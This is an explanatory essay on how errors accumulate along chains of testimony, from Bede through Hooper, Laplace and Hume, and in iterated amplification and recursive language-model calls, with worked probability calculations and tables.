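# How errors build up along chains of testimony and through repeated amplification, and what could correct them

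## What testimony chains and iterated amplification are, and how errors add up in them

A testimony chain is a series of tellers in which each reports what the one before said, and only the first had direct access to the fact. Rumours and much of what survives about the distant past are passed on this way. Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence on questions too hard for any person to judge. A person splits such a question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, the person combines the answers, and the results become training material for the next model. Both processes depend on many small, connected steps, so an error rate that looks harmless at a single step can ruin the final result. Mathematicians began calculating how credible a much-repeated report is in the 1690s. Engineers later faced a similar problem in machines with unreliable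 parts, and AI safety researchers encountered it again around 2016, when Paul Christiano was developing amplification.

### A report that reaches a historian

The Northumbrian monk Bede, who finished his history of the English church in about 731, recorded every link in one chain of testimony. In the 630s an Irish holy man named Fursey settled in East Anglia, fell ill and had visions, including one in which angels showed him four fires that would consume the world. An old monk of Bede's monastery used to say that "a very sincere and religious man" had met Fursey and heard about the visions from him. The story was therefore passed on three times, from Fursey to the unnamed man, then to the monk, then to Bede. The monk added that Fursey had told his story in a hard frost, wearing a thin garment, and had sweated as if in the heat of summer. The unnamed man would have seen the sweating himself,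 so that detail was passed on only twice before it reached Bede.

Bede paid close attention to the character of each teller. Cynemund, whom he calls "a most faithful priest of our church", told him of another miracle, a storm that the priest Utta calmed with holy oil. Cynemund had heard the story from Utta. Bede does not ask how reliable a whole chain is when each teller is very reliable but not perfect.

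The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a chain as speakers A1 to An followed by a hearer. Several philosophers hold that the hearer knows something on the last speaker's word only if A1 knew it in some way other than testimony. Jennifer Lackey and others reject this condition because they think a hearer can sometimes gain knowledge that the first speaker lacked. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) makes the related point that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a second person discovers that the first has evidence for it. If so, adding tellers to a single chain adds chances of error but no new evidence.

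### A hard question that goes through a model

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates amplification with a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. Human judgement of the designs may be poor, and data on how such systems turn out takes ten years to arrive, so nobody has good answers to train a model on. A person can still break the question into which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance and the effects on the city, and construction cost splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The person gives each subquestion to a copy of the current model, reads the answers and decides between the designs.

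Amplification means answering a question by splitting it into parts, giving the parts to copies of a weaker agent, and combining their answers. The branching factor is the number of subquestions each question splits into. The recursion depth is the number of levels at which questions split. For example, the path from the choice of design to total cost, then to construction cost, then to comparable projects has depth three.

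Running all those copies every time is slow, so distillation trains one faster model to reproduce the amplified system's answers. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round. In Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a person first trains a model, A[0], to imitate them. The person working with many copies of A[0] then trains A[1], the person working with copies of A[1] trains A[2], and so on.

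Each round splits a question only one level down. Nobody has to lay out the deeper levels in full, because earlier rounds have already trained the model to answer the subquestions directly. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person. A reader's comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calculates the size of this team. If the starting model contributes nothing, and each amplified system is one person plus two copies of the model, then after n rounds the model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds, that is 1,023 people, any of whom might have made a mistake.

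### The product rule

The per-step error rate, ε, is the probability that one teller, component or model call goes wrong when its input is correct. If it is the same at every step, then n steps in sequence all come out right with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the product rule. If each step succeeds with probability 99%, the chance that all steps succeed falls below one half at the 69th step and is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 steps. For small ε, the formula is approximately e^(−nε), so the chance of no errors depends almost entirely on nε, the expected number of errors. When one error is expected, the chance of none is about 37%, whether the chain has 100 steps with a 1% error rate or a million steps with a one-in-a-million error rate.

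Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues apply the rule to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Each call to the model is a possible point of failure, so a system that errs on 1% of steps should fail after about 100 steps of a million-step task, even though 99% accuracy would count as solving most benchmarks. They note that a single long answer also becomes less reliable as it gets longer, so splitting the task up does not create the danger.

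Engineers call this the series model. A US Department of Defense handbook traces what was probably the first reliability model to the V-1 missile team of the Second World War. According to the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, the series model assumes that parts fail independently and that the first failure brings down the system.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a product bound for multi-step reasoning without assuming that the steps are independent. It assumes only a minimum chance of success at each step, given that every earlier step succeeded. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying these minimum chances gives a lower bound on the chance that every step succeeds. This is why ε is defined for a step that receives correct input.

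But a tendency to fail together changes the total, because it changes the conditional chances. *Product Rule*, a page in the software company PTC's reliability manual, gives the extreme case of two items in series that always fail together. If each works 90% of the time, the pair also works 90% of the time, whereas multiplying the two chances would give 81%. Errors may also be correlated in language models. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) tested a method that evaluates nested expressions one reduction at a time. Accuracy fell with depth, but the decline was not strongly exponential. The paper suggests correlated errors as a reason, though the shape of one curve is weak evidence for that.

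### Why a tree is worse than it looks

A chain of length d has d places to fail. A tree with branching factor b and recursion depth d, with one model call for each question, has

1 + b + b² + … + b^d

of them, which is on the order of b^d. Take b = 10, d = 3 and an error rate of 0.1%. The tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls, and all of them succeed only about 33% of the time. A chain of three such steps succeeds 99.7% of the time.

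| Length or depth | Chain: all steps right | Calls in the tree (b = 10) | Tree: all calls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 11 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 111 | 89.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 1,111 | 33% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 11,111 | 0.0015% |

Let q(d) be the chance that a question of depth d is answered without an error anywhere in its tree. The top call must succeed, which has probability 1 − ε, and so must all b subquestions, so q(d) = (1 − ε) × q(d − 1)^b. Each extra level therefore raises the previous level's reliability to the power b. For 99% overall reliability, the error rate can be about one in 300 steps in a three-step chain, but only about one in 110,000 calls in the tree of depth three.

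A call in a tree is no riskier than a call in a chain, and a chain of 1,111 steps would do just as badly. But "depth three" sounds short, which makes it easy to overlook that the tree contains 1,111 calls.

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of the effect in training. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions of depth d + 1 than the model alone was on questions of depth d, because each right answer at the higher depth required several right answers at the lower depth.

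Results from systems that call themselves while answering are more mixed. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let models write code that launches further model calls on pieces of a long text. On a task that involves comparing pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three. Going from one level to two lowered the score of Qwen3-Coder, a more error-prone model, from 48.0 to 26.0 on a related task but raised it from 44.7 to 68.0 on a document-search task. The paper attributes Qwen3-Coder's worse average at greater depth to syntax errors, which recursion spreads to the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication, found odder failures at depth two. Asked to find a number hidden in a text, a model instead produced physical constants from memory. Extra depth adds both ability and risk, and these scores measure their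 combined effect.

### When one error does not spoil the result

The product rule gives the chance that no step goes wrong. This equals the chance of a correct result only if a single error always spoils the result, which is often not the case.

Errors can cancel when the report is a yes or no, because a second reversal restores the truth. If each teller reverses the report with probability ε, it is right after n tellers with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ). With 100 tellers and ε = 1%, that is about 57%, whereas the chance that no teller reverses it is about 37%. This is still only slightly better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

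Other errors affect details that do not matter to the result. If the old monk misremembered Fursey's thin garment, the account of the visions is unaffected. A slightly wrong maintenance estimate will seldom change which transit design comes out best, and Christiano and colleagues require only that subanswers help somewhat with the main question. Meyerson and colleagues concede that large real tasks may succeed despite a few errors, but they insist on zero because some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate them.

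Later steps may also correct errors in earlier ones. Liu and colleagues note that their bound is a worst case and does not limit a system that can do this. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) models such correction by assuming that each further attempt at a problem fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b. Accuracy then moves toward f/(f + b) instead of toward zero. With f at 20% and b at 5%, it settles at 80%.

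So the product rule gives a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer. The more errors a real process can detect and correct in its later steps, the further it exceeds that bound.

### Steps, levels and rounds

"Length" can mean steps in sequence, levels of recursion or rounds of training, and the product rule needs a different count for each. One toy task in Christiano and colleagues' experiments has all three. The model is given a permutation, which is a rule for rearranging up to 64 items, and must report where an item ends up after k applications of the rule.

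When k = 32, working it out directly takes 32 steps in sequence, each starting where the last one ended. Halving instead splits the 32 applications into 16 followed by another 16, and five levels of halving reduce the problem to single applications. In an idealised run where the model masters one level per round, it can give the answer in one call after five rounds of training.

An error in a sequence or a recursion can spoil the current answer, but it does not carry over to the next question. An error that the model learns through distillation can recur whenever a similar question comes up, including as part of a larger question.

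Rounds of training can sometimes replace further attempts. In the theoretical model in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, if training copies perfectly, n rounds of its basic form of distillation make the new model's first attempt as good as the original model's attempt number n + 1. This improves accuracy only where further attempts were already improving it. In real training, however, *ReSAIL* (2026) reports that a small model trained repeatedly on its own improved behaviour did not reliably keep getting better.

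Papers also count recursion depth differently. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) assign depth 1 to a model that never calls itself. Zhang and colleagues assign it depth 0, which matches the count of levels at which questions split.

### Copies side by side, and where the comparison breaks

The arrangements so far put tellers or calls in series, where all must succeed. In parallel, several copies do the same job. In the simplest parallel arrangement, according to PTC's *System Reliability Model*, the group fails only if every item in it fails. Two independent parts that each work 99% of the time then form a group that works 99.99% of the time.

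The equivalent in testimony is parallel chains, which carry the same report from the same source and whose members do not consult those in the other chains. Bede also had a written life of Fursey, and he refers his readers to it. The book and the old monk's story count as parallel only if the men in the spoken chain did not take their account from the book, and Bede does not say whether they did. Reports also differ from machine parts because people can see whether a pump works, but when reports conflict, someone has to choose between them, usually by majority vote.

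| Testimony | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|
| What the first witness saw | Questions simple enough to answer directly |
| A teller | One model call |
| The report | An answer to a question or subquestion |
| A handover to the next teller | A subanswer going back to whoever asked, or a new model learning from the old system's answers |
| Length of the chain | Levels from the simplest subquestion to the top, or number of rounds |
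| Parallel chains | Several copies answering the same question |
| The historian comparing reports | The person or model combining answers |
| No counterpart | Splitting a question into different subquestions |

The table does not show that tellers only pass content on, while amplified agents create it. Philosophers dispute whether testimony can generate knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives Lackey's case of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution from textbooks without believing it, and whose pupils arguably come to know something that she does not. But the content was already in the textbooks. When a report is garbled, a historian may, with luck, find the original. The system's verdict on the two transit designs has no earlier version to compare it with, so any correction has to come from checking the verdict itself or the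 reasoning behind it.

Copies of a model are also more alike than human tellers are. Fursey's hearer and the old monk had different memories and weaknesses, but two copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistake on the same question. PTC's two items that always fail together were more reliable in series than the product rule predicts, but in parallel they are less reliable than independent items. If each item is 90% reliable, the pair is 90% reliable, while an independent pair would be 99% reliable. Three independent copies that each err 1% of the time would all be wrong on one question in a million. Three copies that always err together would all be wrong on one question in a hundred, as often as a single copy.

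## The first calculations: what a fact is worth after many tellers, 1690 to 1820

The idea that a report loses credit with each teller was familiar before anyone calculated the loss. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690), the philosopher John Locke wrote that a credible man vouching for what he knows is good proof, an equally credible man repeating that report is weaker proof, and a third man attesting "the hearsay of an hearsay" is weaker still. Locke noted that English courts showed the same caution, accepting an attested copy of a record but refusing a copy of a copy, however trustworthy its witnesses.

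Locke criticized people who thought opinions gained force with age. They could treat a claim that deserved little belief when it was first made as certain a thousand years later, only because others had kept repeating it. He answered that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". He wrote that people misquote through passion, interest, inattention or misunderstanding, and that anyone who has checked a writer's citations knows how little to trust quotations of quotations. He did not say how much credibility a claim loses with each retelling.

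### Hooper's arithmetic

George Hooper, a clergyman who later became Bishop of Bath and Wells, anonymously published *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* in 1699. He measured trust in a report by how much someone would pay to insure against its being false. Suppose you are told that you have come into £1,200. If you would pay at most £200, a sixth of that sum, for the insurance, the report is worth £1,000 to you, and you have five sixths of certainty.

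If a second reporter of the same quality passes the news on, you have five sixths of five sixths of certainty, and a third reporter removes another sixth of what is left. This is the product rule, and Hooper noticed that it is also the rule for discounting money. At 6% interest, £100 now is worth £106 in a year, so a reporter who transmits 100/106 of certainty reduces a report's value as much as a year's delay reduces the value of a payment. A payment due in twelve years is worth about half its face value today, so a report passed through twelve such reporters has about an even chance of being true. If each reporter transmits 100/101 of certainty, the report's value falls to one half at about the seventieth reporter. If each transmits 1000/1001, it falls to one half at the 695th by Hooper's count (the 694th by exact arithmetic).

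By contrast, a fact becomes more credible when several reporters each attest to it. If one reporter gives five sixths of certainty, one sixth of doubt remains. In Hooper's calculation, a second equally credible reporter removes five sixths of that doubt, leaving 1/36, and a third reduces it to 1/216.

He also calculated the credibility of a single detail. Suppose a story has six equally notable details and the certainty of the whole is five sixths. If something in it is wrong, the odds are five to one that the error is in one of the other details, so the certainty of each detail is 35/36.

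Hooper then combined these rules to compare spoken and written tradition. He supposed that each teller keeps a spoken story for twenty years and passes on 100/106 of its credit. After 240 years, the story has about half its original credit. But if ten chains of this length agree, the remaining doubt is (1/2)¹⁰ and the certainty is 1023/1024.

Writing does better on both counts. One man is "subject to much Casualty", whereas people can make several copies of a document and keep them in different places and languages, and printed copies are identical. Hooper thought a written record might last 100 or even 200 years and still have a credibility of 100/101. Its credibility would then fall to one half after seventy successive copyings, which would take 7,000 to 14,000 years. Several agreeing lines of copies could leave it more credible than any single copy was at the start. He granted that a long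 text will probably contain a wrong letter somewhere, but an error that changes the meaning is less likely, and one that changes a particular important point is even less likely.

### What the rule for agreement leaves out

The figure of 1023/1024 should look suspicious. Hooper described a report whose credibility had fallen to one half as an even bet, yet his rule combines ten such reports into odds of more than a thousand to one. If ten people each toss a coin to decide whether to say yes or no, and all ten say yes, nobody has learned anything about the fact.

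The mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert traced the cause of this fault in a general formula of Jacob Bernoulli's for combining arguments, and corrected it. In 1797 Pierre Prevost and Simon Lhuilier set out Lambert's correction in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage*, written for the Berlin Academy, and pointed out that Hooper's rule has the same fault. The rule counts every case in which at least one witness tells the truth, but when witnesses agree on a yes or a no, they are either all right or all wrong. Suppose two witnesses are each right five times in six. Out of 36 equally likely cases, both are right in 25, both are wrong in one, and they disagree in ten. Their agreement excludes those ten, so the probability that they are right is 25/26, while Hooper's rule gives 35/36.

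That is a small correction. For less reliable witnesses it is a large one. In general, if a fact is as likely as not beforehand and r independent witnesses of reliability p agree on it, its probability is

pʳ / (pʳ + (1 − p)ʳ).

At p = 1/2 this equals one half for any number of witnesses. Ten exhausted chains are worth no more than one.

The arithmetic of Hooper's rule holds on one reading. Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, treats the rule as the simplest example of combining evidence with belief functions, which let a person leave some belief uncommitted instead of assigning it to the contrary. A chain whose credibility has fallen to one half then has one chance in two of proving the report and one chance in two of proving nothing. But this reading fits poorly with Hooper's talk of even bets, and it does not allow for a chain that has come to carry a falsehood.

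Agreement also counts for less if the chains share a starting point. Prevost and Lhuilier calculated how probable a report is when several hearers of one eyewitness agree on it. If everyone involved is right nine times in ten, one hearer's report is right 82% of the time. Two agreeing hearers raise the probability to 89.0%, and three to 89.9%. Consistent with Locke's ceiling, no number of agreeing hearers raises it above 90%, the reliability of the eyewitness.

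### Craig's date for the end of the evidence

The Scottish mathematician John Craig published a stranger calculation in the same year as Hooper's. In *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne* (the French translation of a Latin work), he tried to work out when the evidence for the life of Christ would run out. His unit, x, is the probability conveyed by one original historian's spoken testimony. He adds the testimonies together and subtracts for suspicion, taking off a tenth of x for each later teller and a hundredth of x for the first fifty years. The total deduction for time grows with the square of the years elapsed, because Craig modelled suspicion as a constant force acting on the mind, like gravity on a falling body.

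With the four evangelists as historians and a new teller every fifty years, the spoken evidence reaches zero after about 800 years. For written evidence, Craig multiplied the starting value by ten, assumed each copy lasted 200 years, and subtracted only a hundredth of x for each copying. In 1696, the date he calculated from, about 28x remained, as much evidence as a contemporary of Christ would have had from hearing 28 disciples in person. It would reach zero in 3150. Craig inferred that Christ must return before then, and cited the question in Luke's gospel of whether the Son of Man will find faith on earth.

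Prevost and Lhuilier easily refuted this. Distance matters only because it usually requires more tellers. If a witness's voice could carry a thousand miles, a listener at that distance would have no extra reason for doubt. Memory does fade with time, but the second teller has a fresh memory of what the first one said, so the decay has to restart at each retelling. If testimonies are simply added together, enough of them give more than certainty. Prevost and Lhuilier also mention a writer named Peterson, who changed the law of decay slightly and got a date of 1789. Craig's date depends just as heavily on his constants, which he chose because they seemed to him not far from the truth.

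### Laplace's tickets

In *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his treatise on probability (third edition, 1820), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered what a teller says when he gets the report wrong, a question Hooper had passed over. In Laplace's example, someone draws a ticket from an urn of n numbered tickets. The first witness announces its number to a second, the second tells a third, and so on. A witness who does not pass on the number he heard is equally likely to name any of the other n − 1.

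Let y(r) be the probability that the number is right after r witnesses, and let p be the chance that the next one repeats faithfully. His number can be right in two ways. Either the number he heard was right and he repeated it, or it was wrong, he changed it, and by luck he changed it back to the ticket actually drawn, which happens one time in n − 1. So

y(r + 1) = p·y(r) + (1 − p)(1 − y(r))/(n − 1).

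If y(r) equals 1/n, the equation gives 1/n again. That suggests tracking how far the report stands above 1/n, and subtracting 1/n from both sides shows that each witness multiplies this excess by (np − 1)/(n − 1). For r witnesses with the same p, the result is

y(r) = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ((np − 1)/(n − 1))ʳ.

As the chain lengthens, the last term shrinks toward zero and the probability approaches 1/n, the prior probability that the ticket had before anyone spoke. A long chain therefore removes only what the testimony added, which bears on David Hume's arguments about fading evidence.

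With two tickets (n = 2), the formula becomes the one Prevost and Lhuilier had already published for yes-or-no reports, in which a second lie restores the truth. With infinitely many tickets, the prior is zero, nobody restores the truth by luck, and the formula reduces to Hooper's plain product. In his popular writing on probability, Laplace applied the plain product to a chain of twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, and got a probability of less than one eighth. He compared the loss to the dimming of objects seen through several panes of glass.

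Suppose there are ten tellers and p = 0.9. With two tickets, the excess of the probability over one half is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, and the final report is right about 55% of the time. With a hundred tickets, it is right about 35% of the time, almost exactly 0.9¹⁰. The hundred-ticket chain still preserves far more information, because it raises the probability of one ticket from 1% to 35%, while the two-ticket chain raises it only from 50% to 55%.

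### Noise in place of tickets

The economist Robin Hanson found that belief should move back toward the prior in a similar way when a report is about size. In *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, the chance of a disaster above a given severity falls as a power of that severity, and someone receives a noisy signal about the next disaster. Small disasters greatly outnumber large ones, so an alarming signal often comes from a small disaster and a large error. A sensible listener therefore discounts the signal, and on a logarithmic scale the discount grows with the square of the noise.

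Hanson later modeled the signal passing along a reporting chain, in which noise grows exponentially with length. In his example, a disaster's frequency is inversely proportional to its death toll, and the next disaster will kill everybody. The original signal has a standard deviation of a factor of ten but is still clear evidence of an unprecedented disaster. Seven people then relay it, each increasing the standard deviation by 10%. The noise nearly doubles (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), which is enough to bring the median estimate down to about one death. A listener with no warning would have guessed close to that, because if the smallest disaster kills one person, half of all disasters in this model kill fewer than two.

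One of Hanson's remedies is to let only the first few people adjust the claim and have everyone after them quote it with its source. This amounts to replacing spoken tradition with written copies, as Hooper recommended.

### Whether the order of tellers matters

In Laplace's formula, a careless witness does the same damage at the start of the chain as at the end, because the factors can be multiplied in any order. Prevost and Lhuilier drew this conclusion explicitly for yes-or-no reports. The conclusion depends on a teller being as likely to turn a yes into a no as a no into a yes.

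Real tellers may make one kind of error more often than the other, and then their order can matter. Suppose a careful teller errs one time in ten in either direction, while a forgetful one drops half of all true alarms but invents an alarm only one time in ten when there is none. If a true alarm is as likely as not beforehand, an alarm reported at the end of the chain is genuine about 77% of the time when the careful teller goes first and about 74% when the forgetful one does. If a teller who seldom drops an alarm but invents one half the time when there is none takes the forgetful one's place, the reported alarm is more reliable when the careful teller goes second, though only by about a percentage point.

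Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, asked lay people to judge chains of hearsay in which two witnesses of different reliability swapped places. Their Bayesian calculation gives more weight to one order. Only 24.59% of participants identified it, while 49.18% concluded that order has no effect. Their mistake is understandable, since order has no effect in the models of 1797 and 1820.

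### Why agreement is worth more when there are many ways to be wrong

Now let two separate chains name the same ticket. Both may be right, with probability y². Or both may be wrong and still have arrived at the same number, with probability (1 − y)²/(n − 1). The agreed ticket is therefore the right one with probability

y² / (y² + (1 − y)²/(n − 1)).

For chains of ten tellers at 0.9, this gives:

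| Tickets | Before any testimony | One chain | Two agreeing chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 61% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 77% |
| 100 | 1% | 35% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 35% | 99.7% |

With two tickets, two chains that are both wrong must report the same number, because there is only one wrong number. With a hundred tickets, two wrong chains report the same number only one time in 99. Two matching reports can then be nearly conclusive, even if each chain alone is more likely wrong than right. Hooper's confidence in agreeing traditions was reasonable for a detailed story, which can go wrong in many ways, but not for a yes-or-no answer.

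In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace makes the same point with two direct witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. If both report the same number out of a hundred possible numbers, the chance that they are both lying is 1 in 2,080. If there are only two possible numbers, the chance is 1 in 22.

These calculations all assume that errors scatter, and Laplace knew that they may not. Witnesses may confer, they are more likely to mistake a ticket for one that resembles it, and a liar may have a reason to prefer a particular number. Laplace worked out the effect of such a preference for a single witness who lies one time in ten about a draw from a thousand numbers. If the lies are spread evenly over the other numbers, the announced number is right 90% of the time. If one lie in nine names number 79, because the witness has staked money on it, an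 announcement of 79 is right only 7.5% of the time. Two chains that both tended towards the same error would often agree on it, and the table would badly overstate how likely the number they agreed on was to be correct.

### Can anything stop the decay?

Hooper thought that parallel lines of copies might make a record more credible after seventy successive copyings than it was at first. Laplace was less hopeful, writing that monuments and printing can lessen the decay of credibility but never abolish it. In the *Philosophical Essay* he called printing a great resource that the ancients lacked, but predicted that physical and moral upheavals would make even the best-attested facts doubtful after thousands of years.

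His formula supports his claim for any fixed number of chains that stay separate until the end. The probability that the report is true falls to 1/n for each chain, and it is also 1/n when the chains agree. The formula does not determine what happens if people compare reports along the way.

Prevost and Lhuilier had already tried a scheme of that kind. They assumed that a falsehood, once in a chain, never turns back into truth. Two chains of two witnesses each report to one judge, and when the chains agree, the four people count as one "composite witness". Four composite witnesses, arranged in the same way, form a larger one, and so on. Reliability rises with each stage if an individual witness's reliability is above about 0.83, and falls if it is below. Starting from 0.9, the reliability is 0.948 for a composite of four people, 0.987 for sixteen and 0.9993 for sixty-four. Starting from 0.8,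 the same three stages give 0.76, 0.65 and 0.35.

This is a threshold, a per-step error rate below which redundancy can keep total error down through any number of stages. The result requires the number of witnesses to quadruple at every stage, and Prevost and Lhuilier stressed that the gain comes from this growth, not from the handing down. The calculation also covers only cases in which the chains agree, and gives no rule for when they differ. John von Neumann supplied one for machines in the 1950s by having components vote at each stage.

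The two men called their arrangement completely fictitious, but they did guess where real traditions fall. A striking fact such as Caesar's victory over Pompey seems to lose almost nothing over the centuries, so its tellers probably average about five sixths or better. The two men would trust one person who had read an observatory's thermometer more than several people who repeated the reading after it had passed through three or four others. They did not have the collection of observations needed to test these guesses.

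## Does evidence fade along a chain? Hume's arguments and the replies

In Book 1 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume presents two arguments that evidence should dwindle to nothing as a chain gets longer, though he gives no formula for the decay of testimony. The first is about ancient history, and Hume thought he could answer it. He thought the second, which applies to anyone who checks their own reasoning, had no rational answer.

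### Why nobody doubts Caesar

Hume held that belief is a kind of liveliness in an idea. This liveliness comes from something a person sees or remembers, such as the words on a page, and weakens with each further inference. In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, chapter 1.3.13 of the *Treatise*, he applies this to history. News of an event in ancient Rome passed through many people before a historian wrote it down, and then through copy after copy, so a modern reader's belief depends on "many millions of causes and effects". By this reasoning, the evidence should have vanished by now or be disappearing. Yet Hume found it contrary to common sense that people could ever doubt that Julius Caesar existed, even after a thousand ages, if they still had printing and scholarship.

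Hume answers that the links are all of one kind, because each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists. "After we know one we know all of them", he writes, so the mind moves along the chain without stopping at each link, and the belief loses little of its liveliness. If the links were all different and each needed separate thought, no belief would remain at the end.

This may well explain why people go on believing in Caesar, but it is a much weaker reason for them to do so. The product rule applies however alike the copyings are, so even a small chance of corruption at each one will eventually corrupt most passages. Hume avoids this result by supposing that the historical evidence starts as an "entire proof", his term for evidence from experience without exceptions. He concedes that if the links were merely probable, as Hooper and Craig had assumed, every history and tradition would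 eventually lose all its force.

A better argument is close to Hume's. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a tradition's copyists were careful, and thinks that careful copyists never garble a major fact while careless ones garble it at once. The reader should then be 90% confident in the fact after one copying or a thousand, because a single doubt covers all the copyists. Ten separate doubts of the same size, one per copyist, would leave only 35% confidence. The similarity of the links therefore does matter to the evidence, but only for doubts that the links share. It doesn't protect against accidents, such as a skipped line, that affect each copy separately.

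Coady (1992) objects to an earlier step in Hume's argument, the claim that readers know the connection between one copy and the next only by experience and observation. Coady thinks philosophers who distrust other people's word rely on an illusory ideal of "autonomous knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of his objections to the view that people must establish the reliability of testimony without relying on testimony. One is that the attempt is circular or never ends, since checking Alice's word may require Bill's, and checking Bill's may require Carly's. The other is that nobody has the time or resources to confirm more than a fraction of what they hear about history, medicine or biology.

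Applied to books, these objections mean that a sceptic cannot first measure how often scribes err and then deduce that all history must fade. A scholar who counts copying errors compares manuscripts, and relies on other scholars and old records to know which manuscript came first. Any estimate of the rate of decay therefore already assumes that much historical testimony has survived. The objections do not show that any particular chain is reliable, and a historian who trusts most records can still use them to find that one scribe was careless.

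Coady may have criticized a view that Hume did not hold. O'Brien (2020) reports that Coady took Hume to be a global reductionist, someone who thinks trust in testimony must rest on evidence that testimony in general is reliable. O'Brien uses the *Treatise*'s discussion of history to argue against this reading.

### A doubt about every check

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (*Treatise* 1.4.1), Hume starts from arithmetic. Its rules are certain but people misapply them, so anyone who finishes a long sum should ask how often they have got such sums right, and adjust their confidence to match. But they may have misjudged their record, so they should allow for error in that judgment too, then for error in the allowance, and so on. Hume claims that each new doubt weakens the original belief, even when the reassessment supports it, because the reassessment is itself only probable. He concludes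 that no belief remains in the end, since "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*".

Hume did not expect anyone to reach that point. He thought people can no more stop judging than they can stop breathing, and that after two checks, thinking takes such unnatural effort that further doubts have little effect. He concluded that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning, since reasoning alone would destroy it. This conclusion follows only if reasoning alone would in fact destroy belief.

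The discussion of history in 1.3.13 refers forward to this argument. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, suggests that Hume may have thought of repeated checking as similar to passing a message down a line of witnesses, although he never argued for the likeness. He adds that Hume seems to have measured evidence by subtracting the unfavorable cases from the favorable ones and dividing by the total, so that 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones give 0.9 and an even split gives zero. Belief that falls to "nothing" on this scale ends in indifference, not in certainty that the claim is false. A long line of witnesses likewise leaves a hearer with no view about the report, unless the hearer has other information. By contrast, a gambler who needs twenty horses to win should expect to lose.

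### Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000

Many commentators have read Hume's argument as a multiplication of probabilities. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) find the same multiplication in the twentieth-century philosophers C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell, and explain why it is a mistake. Elsewhere they test Hume's argument using the example of a mathematician named Maurice, who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500.

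Maurice believes A, that this is the right total, and B, that he is at least 75% likely to have got such a sum right. He is not sure of B, so he forms a belief C about how probable B is, then a belief D about C, and so on. On the multiplying interpretation, his confidence in A is the probability of A given B, times that of B given C, times that of C given D, and so on without end. If every factor is 0.9, the product approaches zero.

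But A can be true when B is false. Maurice may be worse at sums than he thinks and still have the right total, perhaps because he made two mistakes that canceled. The rule of total probability counts both cases:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B).

The product leaves out the second term. Write α for the probability that a claim is true if the next one up is true, and β for the probability that it is true if the next one up is false. Since P(not-B) is 1 − P(B), the rule becomes

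P(A) = β + (α − β) × P(B).

The same rule gives P(B) from P(C), and so on up the chain. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5 at every link, Maurice's confidence in A is 90% if he is certain of B. If he is certain only of C, his confidence in B is 90% and his confidence in A is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 86%. If he is certain only of D, his confidence in A is 84.4%. Each extra link lowers his confidence in A by less than the one before, and it approaches β/(1 − α + β), which here is five sixths.

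The table also shows what happens if the claim at the far end of the chain is certainly false.

| Links | Far end true | Far end false | Difference | Multiplying only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 70% | 16 points | 81% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 78% | 6.4 points | 73% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 82.5% | 1 point | 59% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.01 points | 35% |

After ten links, it makes almost no difference whether the far end is true or false. The difference is multiplied by α − β at every link, and nothing else in the calculation goes to zero. A further doubt doesn't always lower Maurice's confidence in A. With α = 0.8, β = 0.3 and a starting probability of one half, his confidence rises with each level, from 55% to 57.5% and on toward 60%.

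Multiplication gives the right answer when β is zero, meaning a claim has no chance of being true once its support fails. That chance is close to zero for a detailed story, as it was for Laplace's draws from a great many tickets, but not for a sum that somebody may get right despite a poor record.

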